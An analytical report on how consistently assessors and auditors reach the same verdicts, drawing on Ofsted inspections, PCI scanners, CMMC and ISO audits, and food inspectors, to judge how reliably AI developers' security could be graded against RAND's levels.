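The inspectors reached the same decision at 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. At 13 schools both said "still good", at eight both wanted more evidence, and at one both thought the school might be outstanding. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795, which counts a disagreement between the top and bottom outcomes twice as heavily as one between neighbouring outcomes. Counting all disagreements equally gives a kappa of about 0.85.

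At one of the two schools where they disagreed, both inspectors wanted a full inspection but for opposite reasons. Both had attended the same opening meeting, but one thought the school's leaders were so strong that the school might be outstanding, while the other wasn't sure it was still good. They would have appeared to agree if only their requests for a full inspection had been recorded.

At the other school, the lead inspector toured the classrooms with the headteacher and spoke to the chair of governors. The second inspector had to do the same with a less senior member of staff and a different governor. The lead inspector decided that the school was still good, while the second wanted to find out whether it was outstanding. Ofsted blamed the disagreement on the design of the test, because the second inspector would normally have had access to the same people. But assessors of an AI developer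 may also get different answers depending on which engineers are free.

Ofsted also asked inspectors to write down their provisional view three times during the day. At 20 of the schools, both inspectors recorded one at the first point, usually mid-morning. Five of those pairs disagreed then, but only two still did at the end of the day.

At one school, the second inspector was worried about child safety by 10:15, after an unconvincing interview with the chair of governors. The lead inspector was touring the school at the time and noticed nothing wrong until pupils mentioned bullying. By the end of the day, both had asked for a full inspection. Because they relied on different evidence, their agreement is a better sign that the problem was real than if they had sat in the same interview.

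This is encouraging for assessments against RAND's levels, because it suggests that a day of collecting evidence can increase agreement between assessors as well as reduce it. The evidence would be stronger if the inspectors had never met during the day. Ofsted dropped one inspection because the lead inspector had influenced the other inspector. Independent observers attended four of the 24 inspections it kept, and at one they saw the inspectors carry out activities together and discuss whether to ask for a full inspection. Ofsted was "reasonably confident" that such contact had little effect on the results.

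The sample was also small and rather favourable. Ofsted had hoped for about 80 schools but got 24, so a 95% interval around the agreement rate runs from about 73% to 99%. Headteachers could refuse to take part. A critic in Tes, an education magazine, objected that the test used only Her Majesty's Inspectors and left out the contracted inspectors whose reliability worried schools more. The critic also pointed out that Ofsted credited its training and quality checks for the high agreement without having tested either.

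The choice of outcomes probably also helped inspectors agree, because one who was unsure about a school and one who was sure it was bad could both ask for more evidence. Of the eight schools where both inspectors did this, full inspections found that two were still good, three required improvement and three were inadequate. The inspectors agreed on what to do next, which is easier than agreeing on how good a school is. An assessor who has to mark a control as met or unmet doesn't have the option of asking for more evidence instead.

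Ofsted's 92% and SPICE's 79% measure different things, so they don't show that school inspectors are more reliable than SPICE assessors. An inspector forms one view of a whole school, so small differences of opinion can cancel out, whereas SPICE assessors graded each practice separately. Agreement on RAND's levels could be much lower than either figure, because the levels are cumulative and a single verdict can decide the grade.

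Ofsted could probably have raised agreement further by giving inspectors a list of yes-or-no questions. It rejected that idea in *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019), arguing that most people wouldn't want the "inspection equivalent of a multiple-choice test". That is a reasonable position for schools, where much of what matters is hard to write down, but it is less convincing for a security control such as removing old accounts.

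### One faulty website, six scanning firms

The SPICE and Ofsted studies could not show which assessor was right, because that requires knowing the correct answers in advance. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) set up an online shop with 35 known security flaws. They then paid for, or took trials of, commercial scans that certify shops to handle card payments.

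A scanning service attacks a website automatically from outside and reports what it finds. Six of the planted flaws concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which no outside scan can detect. The industry's rules required the owner to fix 26 of the other 29 before receiving a certificate.

The researchers had each service scan the same faulty shop. They then fixed only the flaws that service required them to fix and had it scan again, until the shop passed. Four of the six firms were on the card industry's approved list. Scanner 4 turned out to use scanner 1's system, so there were effectively five sets of results.

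| Scanner | Price | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws fixed before it passed the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

The last column includes a few flaws that disappeared when the researchers fixed something else. All six firms eventually certified a shop that still had serious flaws.

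The five scanners all found the same seven flaws, all missed another seven and split on the remaining 15. On the seven they all missed, the scanners agreed with each other but were wrong. Two of those flaws were in login pages and let an attacker send commands to the shop's database. Each scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and hiring a second firm from the five would not have revealed either. Scanner 2 wrongly reported a flaw of this type elsewhere on the site, and the researchers had to change their code to clear the report.

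Even when the scanners found the same flaw, they could judge it differently. The shop's database was open to connections from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the rules. Every scanner detected this, but only scanners 2 and 5 required the researchers to fix it. The others listed it as minor or as information. The rule was clear, so better wording would not have changed these verdicts. Changing them would have required someone to check whether the firms were following the rule.

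The rules' numerical threshold does not guarantee consistent verdicts, because assessors may score the same flaw differently. Owners must fix any flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more, but Wunder and colleagues found that professionals often disagree about the answers that determine the score. One of the planted flaws scored 4.3, so a slightly different answer to one question could have put it below the threshold.

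A shop owner who wanted a certificate with the least work would have had a strong reason to choose scanner 3, which accepted the shop after three fixes, over scanner 2, which required 21. Even among the approved firms, the number of required fixes ranged from 10 to 21. A higher price did not guarantee strictness, since scanner 1 cost six times as much as scanner 4 for the same scan.

Rahaman and colleagues then used a less intrusive tool of their own to check 1,203 real websites that take card payments. At least one flaw that should have prevented certification was present on 86% of the sites, and 59 sites had left a database open to the internet. These figures are weaker evidence about the scanners, because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the sites had passed a scan.

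The test covered only automated scans, not the visits from human auditors that larger merchants also need. A person might have noticed that the shop sent passwords unencrypted, which every scanner missed. The test still shows that assessors can differ a great deal even when the system is identical, the rules are mostly explicit and nobody's mood or background can affect the result.

### Defence contractors' own scores

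US defence contractors have to grade themselves against NIST SP 800-171, the standard that RAND incorporates at SL3. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and the lowest possible score is −203. The range is 313 points, so some failures must deduct more than one point.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the score was −142. The company did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts when it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a fraud case, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

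The gap of 246 points is nearly four-fifths of the whole scale. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how differently two people can read NIST SP 800-171, because much more than the reader had changed:

- Eighteen months passed between the scores, so some of the company's security may have changed.
- The company had no consolidated written plan showing the boundaries of each system until January 2021. Its own staff and the consultant may have examined different machines.
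- Contractors need a score on file to win contracts, which gives them a reason to resolve every doubt in their own favour. A consultant has no such reason, and one who also sells repairs may prefer to find problems.
- The government alleged that the company knew it was not complying. If so, the first score may not have been an honest reading of anything.

Time probably explains little of the gap, since the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point from January 2018 to February 2023. Outsiders can't break down the rest, because the published facts include the two totals but don't show which requirements the company and the consultant judged differently. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, adds the whistleblower's allegation that the outside report found the company out of compliance with 78% of the required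 controls. Borderline readings of a few vague words could hardly produce so high a figure.

One of the company's admitted failures involves the word "equivalent", which RAND also uses. From 2018 to 2022, the company used an outside email provider without ensuring that the provider's security was equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. The Defense Department had not yet defined "equivalent", but the company admitted that it had not ensured equivalence at all, so this was not a dispute about how close to the standard a provider had to come.

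The SPICE study also paired insiders with outsiders. The insider was sometimes the stricter of the two, and the company had no contract that depended on the grades. This suggests that incentives matter more than being an insider, although eight assessors at one company are limited evidence.

MORSECORP is also an extreme case that became public because the company's own head of security sued. Many contractors give themselves poor scores. MeriTalk reported that in an industry survey commissioned by CyberSheath, a firm that sells compliance services, the average self-score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, and improved substantially in the latest results. But in the same survey, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores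 May Not Be Accurate*. Contractors may have become less confident because they learned how much the standard requires, so the drop is not evidence that the scores became less accurate.

### Government checks on contractors

Government audits have covered several contractors at a time, but they don't provide two assessments of the same contractor to compare. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors had adequate controls. The inspector general selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts that the auditors could evaluate, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from NDIA, a defence industry association. The government did not yet require contractors to submit scores, so the auditors had none to compare with their own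 findings.

Inside Defense reported that a later audit found military research contractors were failing to protect sensitive information on their networks, although they had promised in their contracts to protect it. The difference between their promise and the outside audit's finding could come from neglect as easily as from a different reading of the rules.

The Pentagon's own assessment centre is a larger source of data. It had examined 357 organisations by the time the Department of Defense (2024) issued the final CMMC rule. In a presentation for the centre, Spence (2022) covered the ten requirements that its assessors most often found unsatisfied. Such a list can show where contractors struggle, but not whether a requirement is hard to meet or assessors read it more strictly than contractors do.

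There appears to be no public comparison of the centre's scores with the scores the same contractors had given themselves. The centre could easily make one by counting, for each requirement, how often the contractor said "met" and the centre's assessors said "not met", and how often the reverse happened. If the disagreements came mainly from differences in interpretation, they should cluster on vaguely worded requirements, and the contractor should sometimes be the stricter judge. If contractors were mostly overstating their compliance, they would be the more lenient judge in nearly all the disagreements, which would occur on precise requirements too.

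There also appears to be no public data, as of 2026, on two outside assessors examining the same defence contractor. The CMMC programme would not have produced much of this data even at full size. It was to require one outside assessment every three years, and the Pentagon expected 135 of these in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. Each contractor would choose its own assessor, and a second assessment would normally cover only the requirements the contractor had failed. The Pentagon also halted outside certification before its planned start on 10 November 2026, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

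Some contractors have probably had two outside assessments, for example a consultant's trial run followed by an official one, but they have good reasons to keep the results private. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises contractors to consider commissioning outside assessments under attorney-client privilege, so that the findings are less likely to be used against them in court. The best evidence on whether assessors agree may therefore be confidential. AI developers could have the same reason to keep their assessments private if a low security grade ever carried legal consequences.

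### AI developers graded by a panel

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A panel of outside experts gives leading AI companies letter grades for their safety practices, and the institute averages the grades.

An average grade doesn't show how far the experts agreed. A company averages a C if all five reviewers give it a C, but also if two give it an A, one a C and two an F. In the first case, a different panel would probably give much the same grade, while in the second the grade would depend heavily on who was reviewing. Only the individual grades, anonymised if necessary, would distinguish the two cases.

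Even those grades would be a limited guide to RAND's levels. The reviewers judge broad areas, such as how a company assesses risk, and rely mostly on public documents and companies' answers to questions. They don't visit data centres or ask to see logs, so they could all agree on a grade without knowing whether the company removes old permissions.

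## What assessors and certification bodies say about their own practice

Researchers have also interviewed and surveyed assessors about how they work. This can show which steps assessors do differently, but not how often two assessors would reach different verdicts on the same company. Most of this research is about quality management, where auditors check whether the way a company works gives customers what it promised. There is less research on security, and much of it is recent.

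### How ISO certification works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for "management systems", the policies, procedures and reviews a company uses to control some part of its work. ISO 9001 covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. A company that wants a certificate hires a private certification body, which sends auditors, because ISO doesn't issue certificates. An accreditation body checks the certification body.

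Two further standards cover the certification bodies' own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements, including impartiality and competent auditors. ISO 19011 gives optional advice on planning, carrying out and reviewing audits, so a certification body can follow some parts and ignore others. Bodies that certify information security must also meet the extra requirements in ISO/IEC 27006 (ISO, 2007).

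Certification under ISO/IEC 27001 takes two audits, according to PECB, a company that trains auditors. In Stage 1, auditors review documents such as the risk assessment and the "statement of applicability", which lists the company's chosen security controls. In Stage 2, they check whether the company does what its documents describe. A company may leave out controls from the standard's catalogue if it can justify doing so, so the auditor has to judge its reasons as well as its controls. An assessor using RAND's lists instead starts from a fixed set of controls.

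### Interviews with quality managers and auditors

In *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024) interviewed the people who write auditors' instructions at South African certification bodies. Three of the ten accredited bodies they identified took part. The interviews concerned ISO 9001, which covers quality management rather than security.

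The three managers had attended the same ISO 19011 training but interpreted some of the standard's clauses differently, so they gave their auditors different procedures and documents. Many auditors freelance for several certification bodies and may have to follow different procedures from one week to the next. If AI developers could choose between assessment firms, some of the disagreement about their security might similarly come from the firms' instructions rather than the individual assessors.

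The managers also said that a certification body sometimes skips the visit that would confirm what a company has reported about itself when it already knows the company. They said auditors sometimes check that a company follows a procedure without checking that the procedure produces the right result, and that some auditors add their own requirements to those in the standard.

The managers interviewed by Sepeng and colleagues said commercial pressure makes this worse. They said some bodies issue certificates in return for more business, or send out auditors who aren't yet competent because clients are waiting. Sepeng and colleagues attribute many of these practices only to "some" bodies, so the managers may have been describing competitors, whom they have an obvious reason to think badly of. The interviews are better evidence that the three bodies interpret ISO 19011 differently, because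 on that subject each manager was describing their own work.

The doctoral thesis *Quality management system auditing* (Kuceja, 2017), written by a practising auditor, compares what auditors say with what they do. Kuceja sat in on five ISO 9001 audits of small companies, each carried out by one auditor, and interviewed the auditors about how they reach their decisions.

Most of the five assessors struggled to explain how they judge whether a company manages its staff and equipment properly. Most said that a lack of customer complaints was a good sign, and one said that he judged documents subjectively. Four did not know what the standard requires for measurement, analysis and improvement, the part under which a company must look for its own mistakes.

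Kuceja's recordings suggest that the auditors often decided in advance what they wanted to find. He counted 296 open questions and a total of 818 closed questions, leading questions or comments, and requests for particular evidence. One auditor brought a checklist on which he had already filled in the evidence he expected. Some asked for a training schedule, which the standard doesn't require. The auditors voiced 65 judgements, none of which referred to the standard. One auditor backed down 14 times when the client resisted.

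An assessor of an AI developer could affect the evidence in the same way. If assessor A asks, "You remove old permissions every month, don't you?", the security manager will probably say yes. If assessor B instead asks the manager to show how the team removed the last ten, B may find that nobody has removed any since spring.

The audits were also short. All five took about five hours, although the certification rules allotted 10 hours to three of them, 16 to another and 18 to the last. The shortfall is smaller if the allotted time also covers preparation and writing the report. Still, the largest audit took no longer than the smallest, which suggests that the auditors had a fixed routine. An assessor with five hours will check fewer accounts than one with 18, even if they interpret the standard the same way.

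Kuceja concluded that a certificate doesn't guarantee that a company meets ISO 9001. His evidence is limited, since he watched only five audits, classified all the remarks himself and worked in the same market as the auditors. He admits that his first classification was too judgemental and that he had to redo it. No two auditors visited the same company, so we can't tell whether their different habits would have led to different verdicts.

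### What is known about ISO/IEC 27001 auditors

There is much less evidence about ISO/IEC 27001. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (Heuchert and Hastings, 2026) notes that research on the standard has mainly studied the organisations seeking certificates rather than their assessors. Suhonen's thesis, *Factors that affect the decision to certify against ISO/IEC 27001* (2019), also found little research on certification.

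Practitioners do describe some differences between auditors. Interviewed on *ISO 27001 Certification*, a podcast from Advisera, which sells compliance products, Aron Lange said that some auditors ask for policies and records before the audit and use them to guide their interviews. Some also get access to the audited company's systems and inspect them directly. An auditor who does neither depends more on what staff say and choose to show.

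Auditors probably agree most about missing paperwork, because it takes less judgement to see that a document doesn't exist than to decide whether one is any good. NQA, a certification body, warns companies that if they lack a document the standard requires, they will almost certainly receive a nonconformity, a formal finding that they have failed a requirement.

The largest set of results comes from DNV, another certification body. Its *Insights from auditing information security management systems* covers its 2018 audits of more than 1,700 companies. Auditors found at least one nonconformity at 40% of them. 27% of companies fell short on risk assessment, often because they had no scales for rating how likely or serious a risk was.

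Only 3% failed a requirement that closely resembles RAND's SL2 control on permissions. The standard requires companies to review users' access rights "at regular intervals" but sets no maximum interval. DNV says that the companies that failed had done no review or only part of one, and doesn't mention any that reviewed access too rarely. Perhaps auditors accept almost any interval a company chooses. They would then agree with one another, but a company that reviews access every three years could get the same verdict as one that reviews it monthly. DNV's figures can't confirm this, because they don't include the intervals or a second audit of any company.

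### A survey of CMMC assessors

The best evidence on how security assessors choose what to check comes from the US defence department's CMMC programme. Therrien and Hastings (2026), in *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments*, surveyed certified CMMC assessors, who judge contractors against the NIST requirements that RAND includes in SL3. They invited 556 assessors and received 17 usable replies, ten of them from people who had done more than ten CMMC assessments.

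One question described an organisation with 200 users at four locations that claims to meet all the access control requirements. The assessors had to say what share of its accounts or systems they would check. Their answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%, which for user accounts means from two to all 200. Several suggested 10–20%. Others refused to name a percentage and said they would cover each location, type of system and level of privilege.

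Their answers about training records and vulnerability scans varied just as widely. Some assessors accepted one example, while others wanted to see every training record. The table shows how many assessors chose each answer to the main multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does your firm supply a sampling method? | No 12, yes 5 |
| How much guidance do existing standards give on sampling? | None 7, minimal or unclear 2, general principles 5, highly detailed 2 |
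| How large a sample is enough for a high-risk control? | Under 10%: 2; 10–25%: 5; 26–50%: 2; over 50%: 0; it depends: 8 |
| How often have you seen assessors sample inconsistently? | Very frequently 3, occasionally 9, rarely 2, never 3 |
| Have unclear or inconsistent sampling practices caused problems in assessments? | No 11, yes 5, unsure 1 |

The assessors all work in the same programme but disagreed about how much guidance they had on sampling. Seven said that existing standards give no formal guidance, while two called the guidance highly detailed. They may have been thinking of different documents, or some may count a general principle as guidance when others don't.

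Of the 17 assessors, 12 (71%) said their firm supplied no sampling method. When Therrien and Hastings asked these 12 where their approach came from, half said individual assessors created it, and a third said the assessment team worked it out together. Across all 17, the most common influences on sample size were the size or complexity of the organisation (14 assessors), the assessor's own experience or judgement (13) and risk (12), while only two assessors used a statistical model.

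The last two rows of the table seem to conflict. Most of the assessors (71%) had seen inconsistent sampling occasionally or very frequently, but 65% didn't blame sampling for problems in assessments. Both could be true if most contractors clearly meet or clearly fail a given control, because a small sample and a large one would lead to the same verdict. Assessors on one team may also settle their differences before the client notices. Or sampling may cause wrong verdicts that nobody discovers, since contractors rarely get a second assessment.

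These percentages are very uncertain. The 17 respondents were the 3% who chose to reply, and assessors annoyed by inconsistent sampling were probably more likely to reply. Even for a random sample of 17, a rough 95% interval around the 71% would be 47% to 87%. Several respondents may also work for the same firm, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous.

Therrien isn't neutral either. He is chief strategy officer of the assessment firm Kieri Solutions, according to the podcast Secure Talk, and the study grew out of inconsistencies seen during real assessments. This makes the finding that 65% didn't blame sampling more convincing, because the choice of topic and the way people volunteered should both have led more of them to blame it.

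Assessors in the survey said they would check very different amounts of evidence. The podcast's description implies that two assessors can give the same contractor completely different scores, but the survey didn't test this because nobody in it graded a contractor.

### How sampling alone can split two verdicts

Suppose six of a developer's 200 accounts lack a required protection, such as a second login step. Assessors A and B agree on what the control requires and that one unprotected account means the control is "not met". They differ only in how many accounts they check, and each picks them at random.

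An assessor who checks n accounts wrongly records the control as met if all six faulty accounts escape the sample. The first faulty account escapes with probability (200 − n)/200. If it does, the n checked accounts are all among the other 199, so the second escapes with probability (199 − n)/199, and so on. The chance that all six escape is therefore:

(200 − n)/200 × (199 − n)/199 × (198 − n)/198 × (197 − n)/197 × (196 − n)/196 × (195 − n)/195

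Assessor A checks 3% of the accounts, so n is 6:

194/200 × 193/199 × 192/198 × 191/197 × 190/196 × 189/195 ≈ 0.83

A finds a faulty account only about 17% of the time. Assessor B checks 20%, so n is 40:

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 × 155/195 ≈ 0.26

Assessor A finds at least one fault about 17% of the time, and assessor B about 74%. They give opposite verdicts when only one finds a fault, which happens with probability 0.17 × 0.26 + 0.83 × 0.74, or about 66%. Both sample sizes are within the range the surveyed assessors proposed.

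If A and B had to check the same number of accounts, they would agree for some numbers but not others, as the last column of the table shows.

| Accounts each assessor checks | Chance that one assessor finds a fault | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 6% | 11% |
| 6 (3%) | 17% | 28% |
| 20 (10%) | 47% | 50% |
| 40 (20%) | 74% | 38% |
| 100 (50%) | 99% | 3% |
| 190 (95%) | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

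If both assessors check 20 accounts (10%), each has about an even chance of finding a fault, so they disagree about half the time. If both check only two (1%), they agree more often, but mostly because both miss all six faults and wrongly pass the developer. A rule that set the sample at 1% rather than 10% would therefore produce more agreement but worse verdicts. To reach verdicts that are both consistent and right, the assessors would have to check about half the accounts or more.

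Sampling matters much less when a company has many faults. If 60 of the 200 accounts lacked the protection, a sample of six would include at least one of them 89% of the time, and a sample of 40 would almost always do so. A and B would then give opposite verdicts only about 11% of the time. This is consistent with the view of the assessors who had seen inconsistent sampling but didn't think it caused problems. Inconsistent sampling would cause problems mainly at organisations that do nearly everything right, such as a developer close to reaching a security level.

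The choice of accounts can also matter more than the number. Suppose all six faulty accounts are among the developer's ten administrator accounts. Only four of the ten are then sound, so an assessor who checks any six of them is certain to find at least two faulty ones. This assessor would do better with six accounts than B does with 40. But if the faults were all on ordinary accounts, the same assessor would find none. Several of the surveyed assessors said they would sample separately from each level of privilege, which protects against overlooking either group.

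At an AI developer, software could often check the settings of all 200 accounts in about the time it takes to check six. Sampling is harder to avoid when the evidence comes from interviews, data centre visits or records that someone has to read. RAND doesn't say how much of this evidence an assessor should examine, or how many faults to tolerate.

### Rules meant to make assessors alike

The CMMC programme tries to make assessors more uniform by certifying them, authorising their firms and forbidding them to advise the contractors they assess. Heuchert and Hastings interviewed two lead assessors about the ban on advice. Both supported it, but said contractors often ask for help anyway. One, who had done more than 80 assessments against NIST SP 800-171, said contractors had asked him for help in at least half of them. He also called the assessment "clunky" and said its wording takes a lot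 of work.

The ban may be hard to apply evenly. If a contractor brings the wrong record, one assessor might ask whether there is anything else to show, while another might mark the requirement as not met. The first has arguably given a hint, and the contractor might pass because of it. Neither of the two assessors interviewed reported doing this, and two interviews are too few to show how often it happens.

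More is known about how the firms were authorised. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (January 2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB is a nonprofit that runs the authorisation process for the Pentagon. A firm had to meet 12 requirements, mostly about matters such as fees, insurance and foreign ownership. The requirements directly about competence were that the firm have a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, and that it pass a CMMC assessment itself.

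The inspector general found that the Cyber AB had authorised:

- two firms without having their signed agreement and code of conduct on file
- four firms without verifying that their quality control leads were certified
- all 11 firms without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead

The Cyber AB accepted a matching company email address as proof that someone a firm listed as an employee worked there. The address can keep working after its owner has left, and it doesn't show the person's job. The head of the Cyber AB said the organization hadn't strictly enforced the certification requirement for quality control leads because it didn't think they needed technical skills. Pentagon officials said they had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but they had never put it in writing.

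These findings mean that authorisation was weak evidence that all the firms were equally competent. They don't show that the firms' assessors were incompetent, because the inspector general examined the firms' paperwork and not their verdicts on contractors. The Pentagon has since required the person who reviews a firm's assessments to be a certified assessor from outside the assessment team. It also told the auditors that all the firms would need new authorisation before doing assessments under the final rules.

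The inspector general's staff also accompanied the Pentagon's own assessment centre while it assessed three candidate firms against the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. They had planned to watch a fourth assessment, but the centre thought that firm wasn't ready because it had misinterpreted the same requirements it wanted to assess other companies against.

The auditors read the three firms' documents, joined the interviews and compared their own conclusions with the assessors' verdicts. They agreed with 328 of the 330 verdicts (99.4%). In the other two, each for a different firm, the assessors had judged a requirement met and the auditors disagreed. A single "not met" was enough to fail a firm, so two of the three firms would have failed under the auditors' verdicts.

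Agreement on individual requirements would probably be lower elsewhere, because these auditors had watched the assessors work and seen the same evidence. Three firms are too few to estimate how often such small disagreements change the overall result, but they show how this could happen with RAND's cumulative levels.

Both disputes were about the same requirement, that an organisation disable inactive accounts after a defined period. At the first firm, administrators "regularly" looked for and disabled unused accounts, but the firm had defined no period. The assessors thought the firm met the intent of the requirement because it had only two employees. The auditors replied that there was no exception for small firms, which might grow. The wording was clear, and the assessors chose to disregard it. RAND's SL2 control on permissions specifies only "frequently", so an assessor who accepted "regularly"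 there would be much harder to prove wrong.

The second firm disabled user accounts after 90 days but had no rule for group accounts, which several people share. The assessors passed it because their team chief had always understood that group accounts were prohibited, although neither NIST SP 800-171 nor Pentagon guidance prohibits them. The agency that runs the assessment centre later conceded that the first firm should have failed but defended its verdict on the second, saying the firm's cloud service didn't allow group accounts. The inspector general asked for documents to prove this and left the finding unchanged.

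## Whether precise criteria, training and second opinions bring verdicts closer

The inspector general could prove that the first firm had failed because the requirement calls for a defined period and the firm had not defined one. One way to reduce disagreement is to rewrite vague requirements so that they can be checked like this. The alternatives are to keep the text and train the assessors or get a second verdict. Few researchers have tested these methods on security assessors, so most of the good evidence comes from inspections of restaurants and nursing homes.

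### Narrower questions and filled-in blanks

NIST publishes its requirements for contractors in SP 800-171 and its instructions for assessors in a companion guide, SP 800-171A. The guide divides requirements into narrow true-or-false statements, called determination statements, that an assessor must settle before giving a verdict. The 110 requirements become 320 statements, according to a vendor's guide, Etactics' *The Definitive NIST SP 800-171 Self Assessment Template*.

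Requirement 3.14.5 concerns malicious software. A contractor must run "periodic scans" of its systems, and must also scan files from outside in real time, as people download, open or run them. If a contractor scans its systems once a quarter, assessor A could accept that as periodic and assessor B could reject it. The guide replaces the question with three statements:

- The contractor has defined how often it scans.
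- It scans that often.
- It scans files from outside in real time.

A and B should now agree about the quarterly scans, because they only have to find the interval in the contractor's plan and compare it with the logs. But they would also agree about a contractor that set the interval at two years and kept to it. They agree partly because the contractor now decides how often is enough, and they no longer have to judge whether the scans are adequate.

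Revision 3 of the standard, which NIST published in May 2024, can close this gap. It has 88 blanks, by Etactics' count, for values such as the interval between scans, and the government agency that owns the information can fill them in. NIST said the blanks would help by "reducing ambiguity and inconsistent interpretation by assessors", according to *Cybersecurity Updates*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. If the agency leaves a blank empty, the contractor fills it in, and a two-year interval is possible again. Revision 3 also reduced the number of requirements from 110 to 97, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but the number of statements to check rose to 509, by Etactics' count.

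In comments on a draft, the Defense Department's chief information officer called the blanks unnecessary because contractors already had to specify such values in their security plans (DoD CIO, 2024). The officer said NIST could suggest a range of acceptable values if it worried about poor choices. The department nevertheless filled in the blanks in a memo dated 15 April 2025, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*.

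The table follows the scanning requirement through its three forms. The weekly interval in the last row is only an illustration.

| Form | What assessors must settle | Quarterly scans | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement alone | Whether the scans are "periodic" | A passes, B fails | How often is enough |
| Determination statements | Whether the contractor set an interval and kept to it | Both pass | How many machines and logs to check |
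| Blank filled with "weekly" | Whether the contractor scans at least weekly | Both fail | How many machines and logs to check |

Even the last form does not specify how assessors should sample evidence. NIST describes its assessments as having "various degrees of rigor" and lets the customer decide how deep and broad they should be.

No published study appears to have measured whether determination statements or filled-in values make assessors agree more. Petronella Technology Group notes that CMMC assessors still use Revision 2, so there has been little chance to observe any effect from the filled-in values. A switch to Revision 3 would be a good opportunity to have the same assessors grade a few contractors under both revisions.

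Splitting a requirement into several statements can increase disagreement as well as reduce it, so the effect is worth checking. Suppose a contractor meets a requirement in full, and each assessor correctly says so 98% of the time. Two assessors would then disagree about 4% of the time. If three statements replace the requirement and each is just as hard to judge, an assessor passes all three only 94% of the time, and two assessors disagree about 11% of the time. To avoid increasing disagreement, the split has to cut the error rate on each statement from 2% to about 0.7%. Assessors probably disagree so often about a word like "periodic" that splitting a requirement that uses it is worthwhile. Splitting a requirement that is already clear, such as 256-bit encryption, would mostly add chances for error.

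Changing an assessment form without changing the criteria seems to have very little effect. In 2005, King County in Washington State gave its food inspectors a checklist of the "critical" violations, about half the total, and left them to remember the rest. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman followed 15 violations whose wording had stayed the same through 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors. They compared how citations changed for violations on and off the checklist, and found no detectable effect from the checklist. Moving a violation from "noncritical" to "critical" had a pronounced effect, even when nothing else about it changed. The study counted citations and did not measure agreement between inspectors, so the checklist might have brought their verdicts closer together without changing the average.

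### Restaurant inspectors in pairs

King County also provides the best test of a remedy aimed at the assessors. Its inspectors usually work alone, and the manager of the food programme, Becky Elias, told *Stanford Lawyer* that restaurant owners often tell them the last inspector did things differently. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which inspectors reviewed one another's work.

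The researchers randomly assigned half the inspection staff to the programme, while the other half carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the programme spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspections, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017) describes the county's protocol, under which each pair visited an area that belonged to neither inspector, so neither had a history with the restaurants.

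In weekly meetings, the group went through the rules that had caused the most trouble. The department used the results to write guidance and plan training, in which teams of inspectors evaluated photographs from real restaurants.

On the joint visits, paired inspectors cited major violations differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed about the risks to food (Ho and Elias, 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). For example, two inspectors watched the same restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to record a violation. An earlier article by Ho and Elias also mentions differences over how serious a risk was, so the code's wording was probably not the only cause.

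The 60% makes disagreement on individual rules look larger than it is, because an inspection covers many rules and a single difference counts. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) model form listed 27 critical violations. If pairs judged 27 items independently and agreed on each with probability 0.967, they would agree on the whole inspection only 0.967^27 ≈ 40% of the time. RAND's levels are cumulative, so they would turn small differences into large ones in the same way.

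Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out on their own. The programme led its inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors also appeared to shrink. This is a stronger result than agreement on a joint visit, because the inspectors were working alone.

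But the programme combined joint visits, weekly discussions, new guidance and training, so the trial can't show which of them worked. A security firm that copied only the joint visits might get a smaller effect. Ho and Elias also say that substantial differences between inspectors remained.

The trial also did not establish whether the extra violations were correct, though some probably were. An inspector with 18 years' experience taught colleagues to ask delis to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer can look spotless and be dirty inside. Anyone who learned this would find real violations they had missed before. Other inspectors may have become stricter because they knew their colleagues were. Either change would raise the number of violations recorded.

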